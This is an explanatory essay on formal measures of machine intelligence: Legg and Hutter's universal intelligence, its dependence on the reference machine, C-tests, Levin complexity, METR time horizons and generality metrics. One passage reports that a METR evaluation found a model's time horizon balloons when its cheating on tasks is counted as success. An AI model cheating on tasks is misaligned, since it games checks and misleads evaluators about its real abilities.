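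Learning quickly raises an agent's score, even though the formula has no separate term for it. An agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment, and the total reward is limited, so it usually can't recover the reward it misses while learning. In the environment that rewards alternating, the reward halves every cycle, so an agent that takes five cycles to discover the pattern has only about 1/32 of the total left to collect.

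Legg and Hutter think this is how it should be. Solving a hard problem immediately shows experience more than intelligence, and solving it with unlimited time may take only patience, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work. They therefore regard intelligence as learning as quickly as the problem allows, and say an agent that does this could be called "data efficient". Their measure thus includes one kind of efficiency, although they reject resource limits as part of the definition.

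An agent can also score well because it starts with useful knowledge, as a trained language model does. Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing such a model directly with AIXI, which starts with no experience. A fair comparison would set AIXI against the model's architecture and training algorithm together, or the trained model against an AIXI that has seen the same data.

The amount of computation an agent uses doesn't affect its Υ, because the environment waits for each action and the value depends only on which actions the agent takes. A program that answers in a millisecond has the same Υ as one that gives the same answers after a century of calculation on many machines. Each cycle is one turn, however long it takes, so an agent can save cycles by thinking for longer within each one. AIXI is the extreme case, using unlimited computation to get the most out of every observation.

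### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can compute Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, and a tester can run only finitely many, so any such test will have flaws that the definition doesn't. Legg and Hutter accept this because they prefer a strong definition with imperfect tests to a weaker definition. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test isn't straightforward.

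In the meantime, the formula is mainly useful for reasoning about agents that have an exact mathematical description, like the table learners, so the agent ranking can give it only limited support. The ranking shows that the formula fits common intuitions about very simple agents, but those intuitions stop giving clear answers at about the point where a measure would become useful, such as in judging whether a person or a good learning algorithm is more intelligent.

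Genewein and colleagues use the score more modestly. They don't try to calculate it for any system, and they say explicitly that they aren't using it literally. They use it to support their picture of intelligence as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. Programs that approximate AIXI exist, and some are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal step in intelligence, so Genewein and colleagues consider them more interesting in theory than in practice.

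## Choosing how much each environment counts

In the toy example, the generalist beat the specialist by six to one because the reference machine had short programs for the two environments the generalist was good at. Suppose we keep the same agents and environments but use a second reference machine, which gives the environments complexities of 5, 4 and 1 bits.

| Environment | K on the first machine | K on the second machine | New weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
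|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.016 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.031 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.5 | 0.097 |

Now the specialist wins by five to one, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Legg and Veness call this dependence on the machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with universal intelligence.

### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

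For each environment in the table, the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most 4 bits. The invariance theorem guarantees a fixed limit on this difference for any two universal machines. But a 4-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 16, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

In prediction, a constant like this matters much less. Leike and Hutter note that if a sequence follows a computable rule, Solomonoff induction (the method behind AIXI's predictions) makes at most a multiple of the sequence's K in wrong predictions. On a machine where the rule takes 300 more bits, the predictor may make hundreds of extra mistakes, but its error rate still falls to zero in an endless sequence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states the theorem with two constants, c and C: the probability that one machine assigns to any string is always between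 c and C times the probability that the other assigns. However, Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor enough machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

Υ has no long run over which the constant could stop mattering. Every score is between 0 and 1, so a factor of 16 can move an agent from near the bottom of the scale to the middle. AIXI has a further problem because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior (its initial weights on environments) makes it avoid some action, it may never find out that the prior was wrong, whereas a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted and so eventually corrects a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

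### Building a machine to suit the winner

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how to rig the weights directly. For any environment, such as chess, a tester can build a machine that runs chess when its program is the single bit 1, does nothing useful if the program starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1, and runs whatever follows eleven 0s as an ordinary program. This machine is still universal, because every environment still has a program. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have less than 1/1,024. An agent's score is half its value at chess plus less than 0.001, so Deep Blue ends up near the top. Hibbard concludes that, without some constraint on the machine, a tester can bias the measure towards any environment.

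Leike and Hutter used the same freedom against AIXI. They start with any *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that a program can compute, such as "do nothing", and any ordinary universal prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment some weight. The construction then goes like this:

1. Define a new environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, the reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
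2. Give the new environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is universal too.
3. While the agent does nothing, the new environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour either. The agent stays about 99% sure (1 ÷ (1 + ε)) that hell awaits if it acts.
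4. Acting is therefore worth less than 0.01 to the agent, even if the ordinary prior promises the maximum reward for it. AIXI does nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. AIXI still maximizes its expected reward, but its beliefs make it expect very little reward from exploring. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

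Leike and Hutter's version of Υ discounts later rewards, so a small enough ε makes AIXI copy the chosen policy through all the early cycles that matter much to the score. AIXI can therefore score near the minimum on an ordinary machine if it is given the dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores near the minimum there.

A test designer can also make AIXI score badly by changing only the test's weights. The designer works out AIXI's first action, then puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

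The same trick can promote any computable policy. Use the dogmatic prior for that policy as the weights of the test. The AIXI built for this machine has the highest score by definition, and it copies the policy, so the policy's own score must be almost as high. On some machine, "do nothing" is therefore very nearly the most intelligent thing an agent can do. (The highest score on that machine may itself be low, so this is a result about rank.)

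Nobody would choose these machines for a real test, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The theorems don't address whether sensible machines disagree wildly, but they do show that the definition of Υ can't determine a ranking until somebody has chosen a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* accordingly expresses doubt that anyone will prove much about the measure, because a theorem would have to depend on the particular choices in the definition or be so general that it is weak.

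### Equal weights, and the case for Occam's razor

Equal weights seem to avoid favouring any environment, and they are possible if the set of environments is finite. Hibbard thinks a finite set is reasonable because one physicist estimates that the universe holds no more than 10<sup>90</sup> bits of information. He replaces programs with *finite-state machines*, which have a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each action. He gives all machines with the same number of states equal weight.

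Hibbard then considers only environments that never return to an earlier state, and proves that every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. For any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 0 at that point has two counterparts in the set that are identical except that one gives 0.5 there and the other gives 1. The agent behaves the same way in all three until it reaches that point, and it can never come back to use what it has learned. All three rewards are therefore equally common whatever the agent does. Hibbard argues that the physical universe satisfies this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from exactly repeating an earlier state.

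He also wondered whether a reference machine could make all agents equal under Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter later built one for agents that care about only a fixed number of cycles. Their weights count every program for an environment, not just the shortest. Each program on this machine begins with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's actions to swap. All strings are equally likely, so on average the agent's choices make no difference.

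A useful measure therefore has to favour environments in which the past is some guide to the future. This justifies favouring order of some kind, but falls well short of justifying 2<sup>−K</sup>. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. It notes that statistical learning theory justifies simplicity as a means to good predictions, without assuming that the truth is simple. Hibbard objects instead that Occam's razor favours short answers, whereas the environments in Υ are questions, and longer programs pose harder questions that arguably deserve more weight.

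Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view and describe the universal prior as mathematically motivated from first principles. This fairly describes halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program, but it doesn't help us choose the machine that reads the program.

Decision theory also has criteria that need no weights. *Maximin* judges an option by its worst result, and *minimax regret* by its largest shortfall from the best possible result. In the toy example, the generalist does better on both, whichever machine the tester uses. Its worst value is 0.1, against the specialist's 0. If a perfect agent could get 1 everywhere, the generalist's largest shortfall is 0.9, against the specialist's 1.

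But neither criterion can rank agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. For every agent, there is also an environment that gives a reward of 1 only after a long series of actions that the agent almost never takes, so every agent's largest shortfall is close to 1. A tester would have to exclude some environments, which means giving them zero weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective* associates intelligence with the ability to specify a "realistic" set of possibilities, and admits that this moves the vagueness into the word "realistic".

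### Repairing the machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the size of the reference machine, for instance by its number of internal states and symbols, while keeping all computable environments in the sum. A tight limit would exclude Hibbard's chess machine, which has to contain the rules of chess. But a small machine could still have a simple bias built in, since an environment that rewards one first action and punishes the others takes hardly any code. If the limit admits several machines, the tester still has to pick one. Legg and Veness tried one small machine and got qualitatively the same results after minor modifications to it. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about machines of a different design, and they ask for tests on more machines.

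Another proposal is to require short translations in both directions, so that each machine can imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths for their own bad machines. The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with −log<sub>2</sub> ε extra bits, rounded up, which is only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translation is roughly as long as the programs for the ordinary machine, the policy and ε combined. This is also short when the policy is "do nothing", so the dogmatic machine would probably pass. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds another bad prior that needs no extra bits in one direction. The requirement also needs a trusted machine to translate to and from, and that machine must still be chosen first.

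Some researchers have looked for a single natural machine:

- Markus Müller let universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution. None exists.
- Averaging over all machines doesn't work either. Young proves, for sequence prediction, that such an average is just another universal prior, and that every universal prior equals an average of this kind under some weights.
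- *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding, and suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for. It doesn't claim to solve the problem.
- *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) uses the physical universe as the machine and measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. That ties the measure to our physics. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the induction method, had found an objective machine himself but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

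### Changing what the weights reward

Weighting by running time makes the weights computable. With Levin complexity, an environment with a 20-bit program that runs for about a million steps counts as 40 bits, because the logarithm of its running time adds 20. Its weight falls from 2<sup>−20</sup> to 2<sup>−40</sup>. This still doesn't stop Hibbard's trick, since a program for the rules of chess runs quickly. The invariance theorem also becomes more fragile, because it now requires machines that can simulate each other with at most a proportional slowdown. Environments with short programs but enormous running times, which may well include our own universe, contribute almost nothing to the score.

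We can avoid weights by asking whether an agent eventually acts optimally in every environment. Leike proves that some agents do this in a certain average sense, whatever the reference machine, by exploring more than AIXI does. But this test is pass-or-fail and ignores any finite period, so an agent can act badly for its first billion cycles and still pass. It also favors reckless agents, because an agent must try every trap in case it leads to high reward. Once the agent is stuck in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal.

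The remaining option is to weight environments by what people care about. Hibbard partly does this by using environments written in an ordinary numerical programming language, without recursion and with both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny programs from dominating, while the maximum keeps the set finite, so complex environments can get more weight than simple ones. Numerical programs tend to respond smoothly to an agent's actions, like much of the physical world. Ben Goertzel goes further and scores agents relative to a chosen distribution of environments and goals. The AI researcher François Chollet lets the tester assign a subjective value to each task.

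This seems to me the best option for a practical test, because people can at least use evidence about which tasks come up to argue about the weights. But the test wouldn't be universal, and it wouldn't give a unique answer even for humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and that no canonical distribution of human tasks exists. A tester who took the weights from a survey of office work would get a different ranking from one who surveyed farmers, and a rat would score badly under either set of weights, however quickly it learned its way around a new building.

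## Grading how hard a task is

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. Psychologists usually grade a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. That method can't grade a question nobody has solved yet, and the tasks that are hard for machines may differ from those that are hard for people. A measure for any kind of agent therefore needs to base difficulty on properties of the task itself.

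Legg and Hutter conclude that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex. The complexity of the environment is a poor measure of difficulty. In their example, an intricate environment is easy because it rewards every action. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people study the game for a lifetime. Legg and Hutter don't use the complexity of the solution in Υ, but it became the basis of another line of tests.

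### The simplest good solution

In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2014) defines a task's difficulty as the length in bits of the shortest policy whose expected reward is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. If the threshold is 0.9 and the shortest policy that reaches it is 12 bits long, the difficulty is 12. An environment that rewards every action has the lowest possible difficulty, and one in which no action helps has infinite difficulty, regardless of the length of the environment's own program.

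The threshold is better than the alternatives, though it may look arbitrary. If a policy had to earn the best possible reward, one small mistake would disqualify an excellent policy, and the grade would measure how hard it is to do the task perfectly. Hernández-Orallo also considers dividing each policy's length by its reward and taking the lowest result. In his illustration, a 1-bit policy that earns 0.42 gets 2.38, a 2-bit policy that earns 0.78 gets 2.56, and no policy gets below 2.38. The 1-bit policy would then determine how hard the task is, even though it misses more than half the reward.

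This definition also changes how a tester can add up results. An agent whose own program is L bits long can't do acceptably in any task of difficulty above L, because its program would itself be an L-bit solution. Its success rate is therefore zero above L, and the tester can simply add the success rates at all difficulty levels. An agent that solves everything up to level 4 scores 4, and one that solves everything up to level 8 scores 8. If each level instead contained one environment and the weights halved from level to level, as 2<sup>−K</sup> does, the two agents would score 0.94 and 0.996. Hernández-Orallo thinks that hard problems should count at least as much as easy ones, which seems right for a test meant to tell strong agents apart. The score still depends on the reference machine, which determines the length of every policy, and the tester still has to weight tasks of equal difficulty.

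Length alone also underrates tasks like Toby's travelling-salesman problem, which has a short solution that takes impractically long to run.

### Why n bits of difficulty mean about 2<sup>n</sup> steps

Levin complexity, written Kt, corrects this by adding the logarithm of the running time:

Kt = the smallest value, over all programs that solve the task, of (length in bits + log<sub>2</sub> of the number of steps)

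The logarithm comes from a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. The method can recognize a solution but has no information about where to find one, so it tries all programs in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of length ℓ for 2<sup>k−ℓ</sup> steps. Shorter programs therefore get more time, and every program's time doubles each phase.

Suppose two programs solve a task. One is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, so its total is 10 + 10 = 20. The other is 16 bits long but takes only 4 steps, so its total is 16 + 2 = 18.

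| Phase | Steps for each 10-bit program | Steps for each 16-bit program | Upper limit for the whole phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1 | 65,536 |
| 17 | 128 | 2 | 131,072 |
| 18 | 256 | 4 | 262,144 |
| 19 | 512 | 8 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 16 | 1,048,576 |

The search succeeds in phase 18, when the longer program has enough time to finish. The shorter one would not have finished until phase 20. Phase k takes at most 2<sup>k</sup> steps, provided that no program is the beginning of another. All the phases up to 18 therefore take fewer than 2<sup>19</sup> steps in total, or about half a million. In general, a task with a Kt of n takes on the order of 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. At 40 bits the limit is about two trillion steps.

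We can now separate the tasks in Toby's puzzle. A 200-bit program that prints ten million identical bits takes about ten million steps, which adds only 23 bits to the 200. For a program that tries all 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> routes through 30 cities, the running time adds 102 bits, even if checking a route takes a single step. A cleverer program that stores the best partial routes needs about 10<sup>12</sup> steps, which adds only 40 bits. The cleverer program determines the task's difficulty unless its code is more than 62 bits longer than the code that tries every route.

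No general method beats Levin's search by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. A solver with some information about the task can also do far better than one that tries everything, so Kt gives only an upper limit on the effort. Including running time creates another problem, because a short program that searches blindly will eventually solve tasks of any difficulty, and its success rate may never fall to zero. The tester then has to limit either the time or the range of difficulties.

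### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already built a test on Kt in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's main paper. They called it the C-test, where C stands for comprehension. The items look like the letter series in IQ tests. To produce them, the designers take a very simple programming language, run through its short programs and record the sequences that come out. The grade of a sequence is the Kt of the best program found for it. Legg and Hutter reproduce several items, including these two:

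| Kt | Sequence | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

The first moves forward three letters at a time. The second interleaves two series, one running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). Other items have a gap in the middle instead of at the end.

Any finite sequence has many possible continuations, so the designers keep only *unquestionable* items, for which no program of similar length continues the sequence differently. For example, they would reject a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if the rule is one a and then two of each letter. These rules are about equally simple, so neither answer should be marked wrong. Showing more letters usually solves the problem, because the wrong rules then need exceptions that make them longer. Legg and Hutter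 mention that a clear gap between the best explanation and the alternatives also makes the right answer less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

A subject's score is the share of correct answers at each difficulty level h, multiplied by h<sup>e</sup> and then summed over all levels. With e = 0, all levels count equally. With e = 1, a subject who solves everything up to level 8 gets 36 points, and one who stops at level 4 gets 10.

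In preliminary trials, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and those who scored well on the C-test also tended to score well on an IQ test. This is good evidence for the grades, because the calculation didn't use human answers. The trials covered levels 1 to 8, and people got very little right from level 8 onwards. These levels can't be on the same scale as the complexities in the table, since most adults would solve a, d, g, j immediately. The 2014 note doesn't explain how the two scales relate.

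Grading tasks takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness complain that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running over two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo quotes this passage and replies that a tester has to do this only once, before anyone takes the test, and that a few well-graded items are better than thousands of useless ones.

Legg and Hutter object that the C-test's subject only watches. An answer in a letter series has no effect on what comes next, whereas success in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". They present universal intelligence as the C-test's extension to environments that respond to actions. Hernández-Orallo disputes this. The program that generates a letter series is also its solution, so the task and the solution have the same complexity. Once the agent can act, the two complexities can differ, and Hernández-Orallo's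 version uses the solution's complexity where Legg and Hutter used the task's. This is closer to what made the C-test work, although his version was a theoretical proposal and the 2014 note reports no new experiments.

### One scale for people, animals and machines

The aim of this work is what Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda call *universal psychometrics*. They want to measure people, other animals and machines on the same scales, derived from the theory of computation.

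Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain why ordinary psychometrics can't simply be extended to machines. Testers already need different versions for children of different ages and for adults with various conditions, and animal researchers usually devise separate tests for each species. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also reject the "machine intelligence quotient" proposed by some engineers, because machines lack a reference population. A difficulty scale in bits doesn't need one, since a 12-bit task has the same difficulty whoever attempts it.

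Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want the same test to work for subjects from hopeless to brilliant and from very slow to very fast, and propose one that can stop at any time and still give an estimate. Fairness also depends on the interface. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through facial cues and speech equipment. He would have done badly on conventional tests for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. A common test therefore has to present the task and accept responses in a way that suits each subject, which requires some judgement about what is part of the task and what is only presentation.

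The results form an *agent response curve*, which shows how often an agent succeeds at each level of difficulty. (Generality separately measures how evenly it succeeds at tasks of the same difficulty.) Psychologists draw similar curves for test questions, with people's ability on the horizontal axis. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues put task difficulty on that axis instead, so an agent's curve doesn't change when somebody tests another agent.

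Bits of difficulty don't depend on a reference population, but they do depend on the reference machine, which weakens the claim to universality. The length of a program in a minimal programming language may have little to do with how hard a task is for a bat or a person. As Legg and Hutter note, a rat learns some relationships much more easily by smell than by its other senses, and program length would not predict this.

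### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, deals with this by choosing a machine that already contains human culture. His new test, C-test ONE, uses a small language model instead of the minimal programming language, and English descriptions instead of programs. The sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N is long and irregular for a simple computer, but "the first letters of the elements" describes it in a few words.

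A second language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule, and a verifier writes out the sequence several times to check that the rule is clear. Gemini then looks for shorter descriptions of the same sequence and for rival rules, such as repeating H, H, L, B, B, C forever. The number of visible terms grows until every rival takes clearly more bits to describe than the best description. Finally, the reference model gets the visible terms and a hint, such as "chemical elements", and must produce the next terms. The number of bits in a hint depends on how probable the model finds it, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The item's difficulty is the number of bits in the smallest hint that works, plus log<sub>2</sub> of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. If the model needs no hint, only the token term counts.

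This procedure starts from the answer, so a weak reference model can set questions for a strong examinee. The reference model only has to apply a rule that it would never have found itself.

With the model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of the 151 generated items passed every check. Twelve language models then attempted these items, and their average success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Ten of the twelve also appear in an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and their abilities on the two scales correlated at 0.76. These are strong results for grades calculated in advance. However, the number of bits for the hint alone predicted success almost as well, with a correlation of −0.78, and the number for the visible terms had a correlation of −0.68. There is therefore no evidence here that the grades improve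 by including running time, the term that distinguishes Levin's measure from Kolmogorov's. This isn't surprising, because 4,000 tokens add only 12 bits on a scale that reaches 380.

I'm less convinced by the claim that the bits form a *ratio scale*, with a true zero and equal units, for measuring the pace of AI progress. The fitted success rate drops to one third at 105 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at 190 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If we read the 85-bit gap as search effort, the stronger model does the work of about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the weaker one, which is surely wrong. The stronger model probably recognizes patterns that the reference model could find only by searching, so the size of the gap depends on which patterns the reference model can't recognize.

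Those units also change with the reference machine. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same point is at 178 bits when the reference machine is Phi-4-reasoning and at 283 bits when it is the smaller Qwen3-8B. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Qwen3-8B certified no items above 190 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first and Claude Opus 5 second with all three reference machines, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one and below it with the other two. The set of certified items also differs between machines, so the machine may not be the only cause of these changes. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are all sequences, in English, and mostly about Western culture.

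### Rating what a task demands

Kt can be calculated for letter series, but not for useful tasks like summarizing a contract. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates tasks using rubrics that describe increasing levels of demand on a set of general capabilities that people find meaningful. A question about an obscure treaty might get a high level for knowledge and a low one for reasoning, while a logic puzzle might get the reverse. The ADeLe (annotated demand levels) collection contains items from common AI benchmarks rated with these rubrics.

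The result is a profile instead of a single number, which helps to explain failures. If a benchmark that is meant to test reasoning mostly requires specialist knowledge, a low score on it may have little to do with reasoning. If all its items are at the same level, it can't distinguish between systems that are all above that level, or between systems that are all below it. A system gets ability levels on the same scales, and a separate program called an assessor uses the demand levels to predict whether a system will succeed on an unseen item. The paper reports high predictive power, including for new tasks and benchmarks. The assessor also uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, because random guessing has a 25% chance of success on a four-option question.

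Successful prediction supports a difficulty scale better than any derivation does, and the levels don't shift when a stronger model appears. But the capabilities come from a human view of what makes tasks hard, and someone who rates a task by how demanding it looks can repeat the mistake of equating complexity with difficulty. For example, Legg and Hutter's intricate environment would look very demanding to anyone who didn't notice that an agent can succeed in it by doing nothing.

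### Timing people instead

METR, an organization that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Hours are easier to understand than bits and don't require a reference machine, but measuring them requires a reference population, which universal psychometrics was meant to avoid. It also requires people who can do the task, and timing just one person on a 270-hour task takes almost seven working weeks.

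Working time also reflects more than difficulty. Addressing a thousand envelopes takes all day but is never difficult. Repeating a step a thousand times adds only 10 bits under Levin's formula. Long tasks are often hard anyway because they leave more time for mistakes. A worker with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake has less than a 50% chance of finishing a seven-hour task. But a machine's mistakes may accumulate at a different rate from a person's, and it may do in seconds what takes a person hours, such as multiplying very long numbers.

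In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider the figures robust, but the gap illustrates the conflict between operational tests and Yudkowsky's rule that a measure should give credit for creative shortcuts. Counting every cheat as a failure breaks that rule, while counting it as a success seems to follow the rule but gives the model credit for the hours people spent on the intended solution.

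Under Hernández-Orallo's definition, a task is only as hard as its simplest acceptable solution. If cheating is acceptable, the task may be much easier than its working time implies, so the higher figure may overstate ability. But finding the cheat could also be harder than doing the work, in which case the lower figure leaves out a real ability. A tester who wants to reward shortcuts therefore has to grade the task again with shortcuts allowed, for example by timing people who know they may cheat.

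## Separating generality from strength

A total score can hide large differences between systems, even when the tester has rated the difficulty of every task. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, ten at each level of difficulty from 1 to 10. A thorough system solves every task up to level 5 and nothing harder. A patchy system solves five of the ten tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks. But the thorough system can reliably solve a level 3 task, while the patchy one has only an even chance. Only the patchy system can solve any tasks at level 9.

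Measuring this difference by how much a system's results vary gives the wrong answer here. The patchy system gets half the tasks right at every level of difficulty, so its results look even, while the thorough system's drop from 100% to zero. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that no system with limited resources can solve everything. It calls a system fully general if it solves all tasks *up to* some difficulty, whatever their kind.

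### Area and spread

Their method starts from the agent response curve (success rate against difficulty). *Capability*, written Ψ (psi), is the area under this curve. Generality takes three more steps:

1. Multiply the height of the curve at each point by the difficulty there, and take the area under the new curve. Call this M.
2. Calculate the *spread*, which is √(2M − Ψ<sup>2</sup>).
3. Divide 1 by the spread to get the *generality*.

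If a system solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, Ψ is c and M is c<sup>2</sup>/2, so the spread is zero. Any other curve with the same area has some successes at higher difficulties, which increases M and therefore the spread. When the curve falls gradually in the shape of a normal distribution, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. A small spread means success falls from nearly certain to nearly impossible over a narrow range of difficulty.

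A normalised version runs from +1 for a sudden drop, through 0 for a flat curve, to −1 for a system that solves only the hardest tasks. The table treats the ten levels as equal steps on a scale from 0 to 10 and adds a perverse system that solves only levels 6 to 10.

| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
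| Patchy | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Perverse | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The tester doesn't have to sort the tasks into domains first. If the patchy system solves every number problem and no word problems, its failures on easy word problems flatten the curve. But a system that succeeds at random half the time has the same flat curve, so the tester would have to repeat the tasks to tell them apart.

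The result also depends on grading the tasks' difficulty independently of the system. If the tester labelled the patchy system's 50 successes "easy" and its failures "hard", it would look perfectly general. Even reasonable difficulty scales can give different results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they graded each flower by how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the data belonged to another species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they graded it by the number of steps a standard decision tree needs to classify it, the most general program was a support vector machine.

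They also prove that generality is an advantage when resources are limited and all tasks are equally likely. If each level takes twice as much work as the one below, as each extra bit does in Levin's search, the patchy system does more than 16 times as much work as the thorough one for the same 50 successes.

### People, rats and programs

On letter series from the C-test, 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed arithmetic progressions but failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

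People's performance can be uneven too. In a test with 23 mazes, 496 people averaged 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they tended to do better on the harder mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some people used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle.

For object recognition, they reused an experiment in which people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it showed. People were the most general and most capable. Only people and macaques consistently scored above 60% on the easiest images. The range of difficulty was small, though, and the human results pooled 1,472 people while the macaque results came from five animals.

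Ten rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Researchers often score this task by counting correct answers in a row from the start, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails. But most of the rats' accuracy barely changed as the number of odours grew, which casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory capacity.

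Based on all their data, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in their results on one benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) asked whether the AI methods that perform best are also the most general. Spearman's law is the disputed claim that general intelligence shows up less strongly in more able groups of people. In the 2021 data, generality clearly fell as capability rose only for the iris programs graded by neighbours, where the correlation was −0.32.

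### Why this isn't the g factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. The *g factor* is a statistical measure that accounts for this correlation. It describes a population, so it can't show how general any one member's ability is.

A hundred copies of the thorough system would all get the same scores, so there would be no variation to explain and no g factor, although every copy is as general as possible. By contrast, if three patchy systems solve 30%, 50% and 70% of the tasks at every level, their scores on the ten levels correlate perfectly. The g factor is then as strong as it can be, yet each system has a normalised generality of 0. The maze data are a milder version of the first case. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were very general.

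The g factor also changes with the population. If someone adds a thousand copies of an odd program to a comparison of AI systems, the other systems may look like the odd ones. The capability and generality of those other systems stay the same as long as the difficulty grades come from the tasks.

This matters for interpreting the evidence on language models, where researchers do find a strong common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one that accounts for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which puts their sample at 591 models, found a figure of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark therefore usually beats them on the others, but it doesn't necessarily solve easy tasks before hard ones. Even the correlation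 between benchmarks has exceptions. In the same 2026 work, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04.

### When a specialist wins

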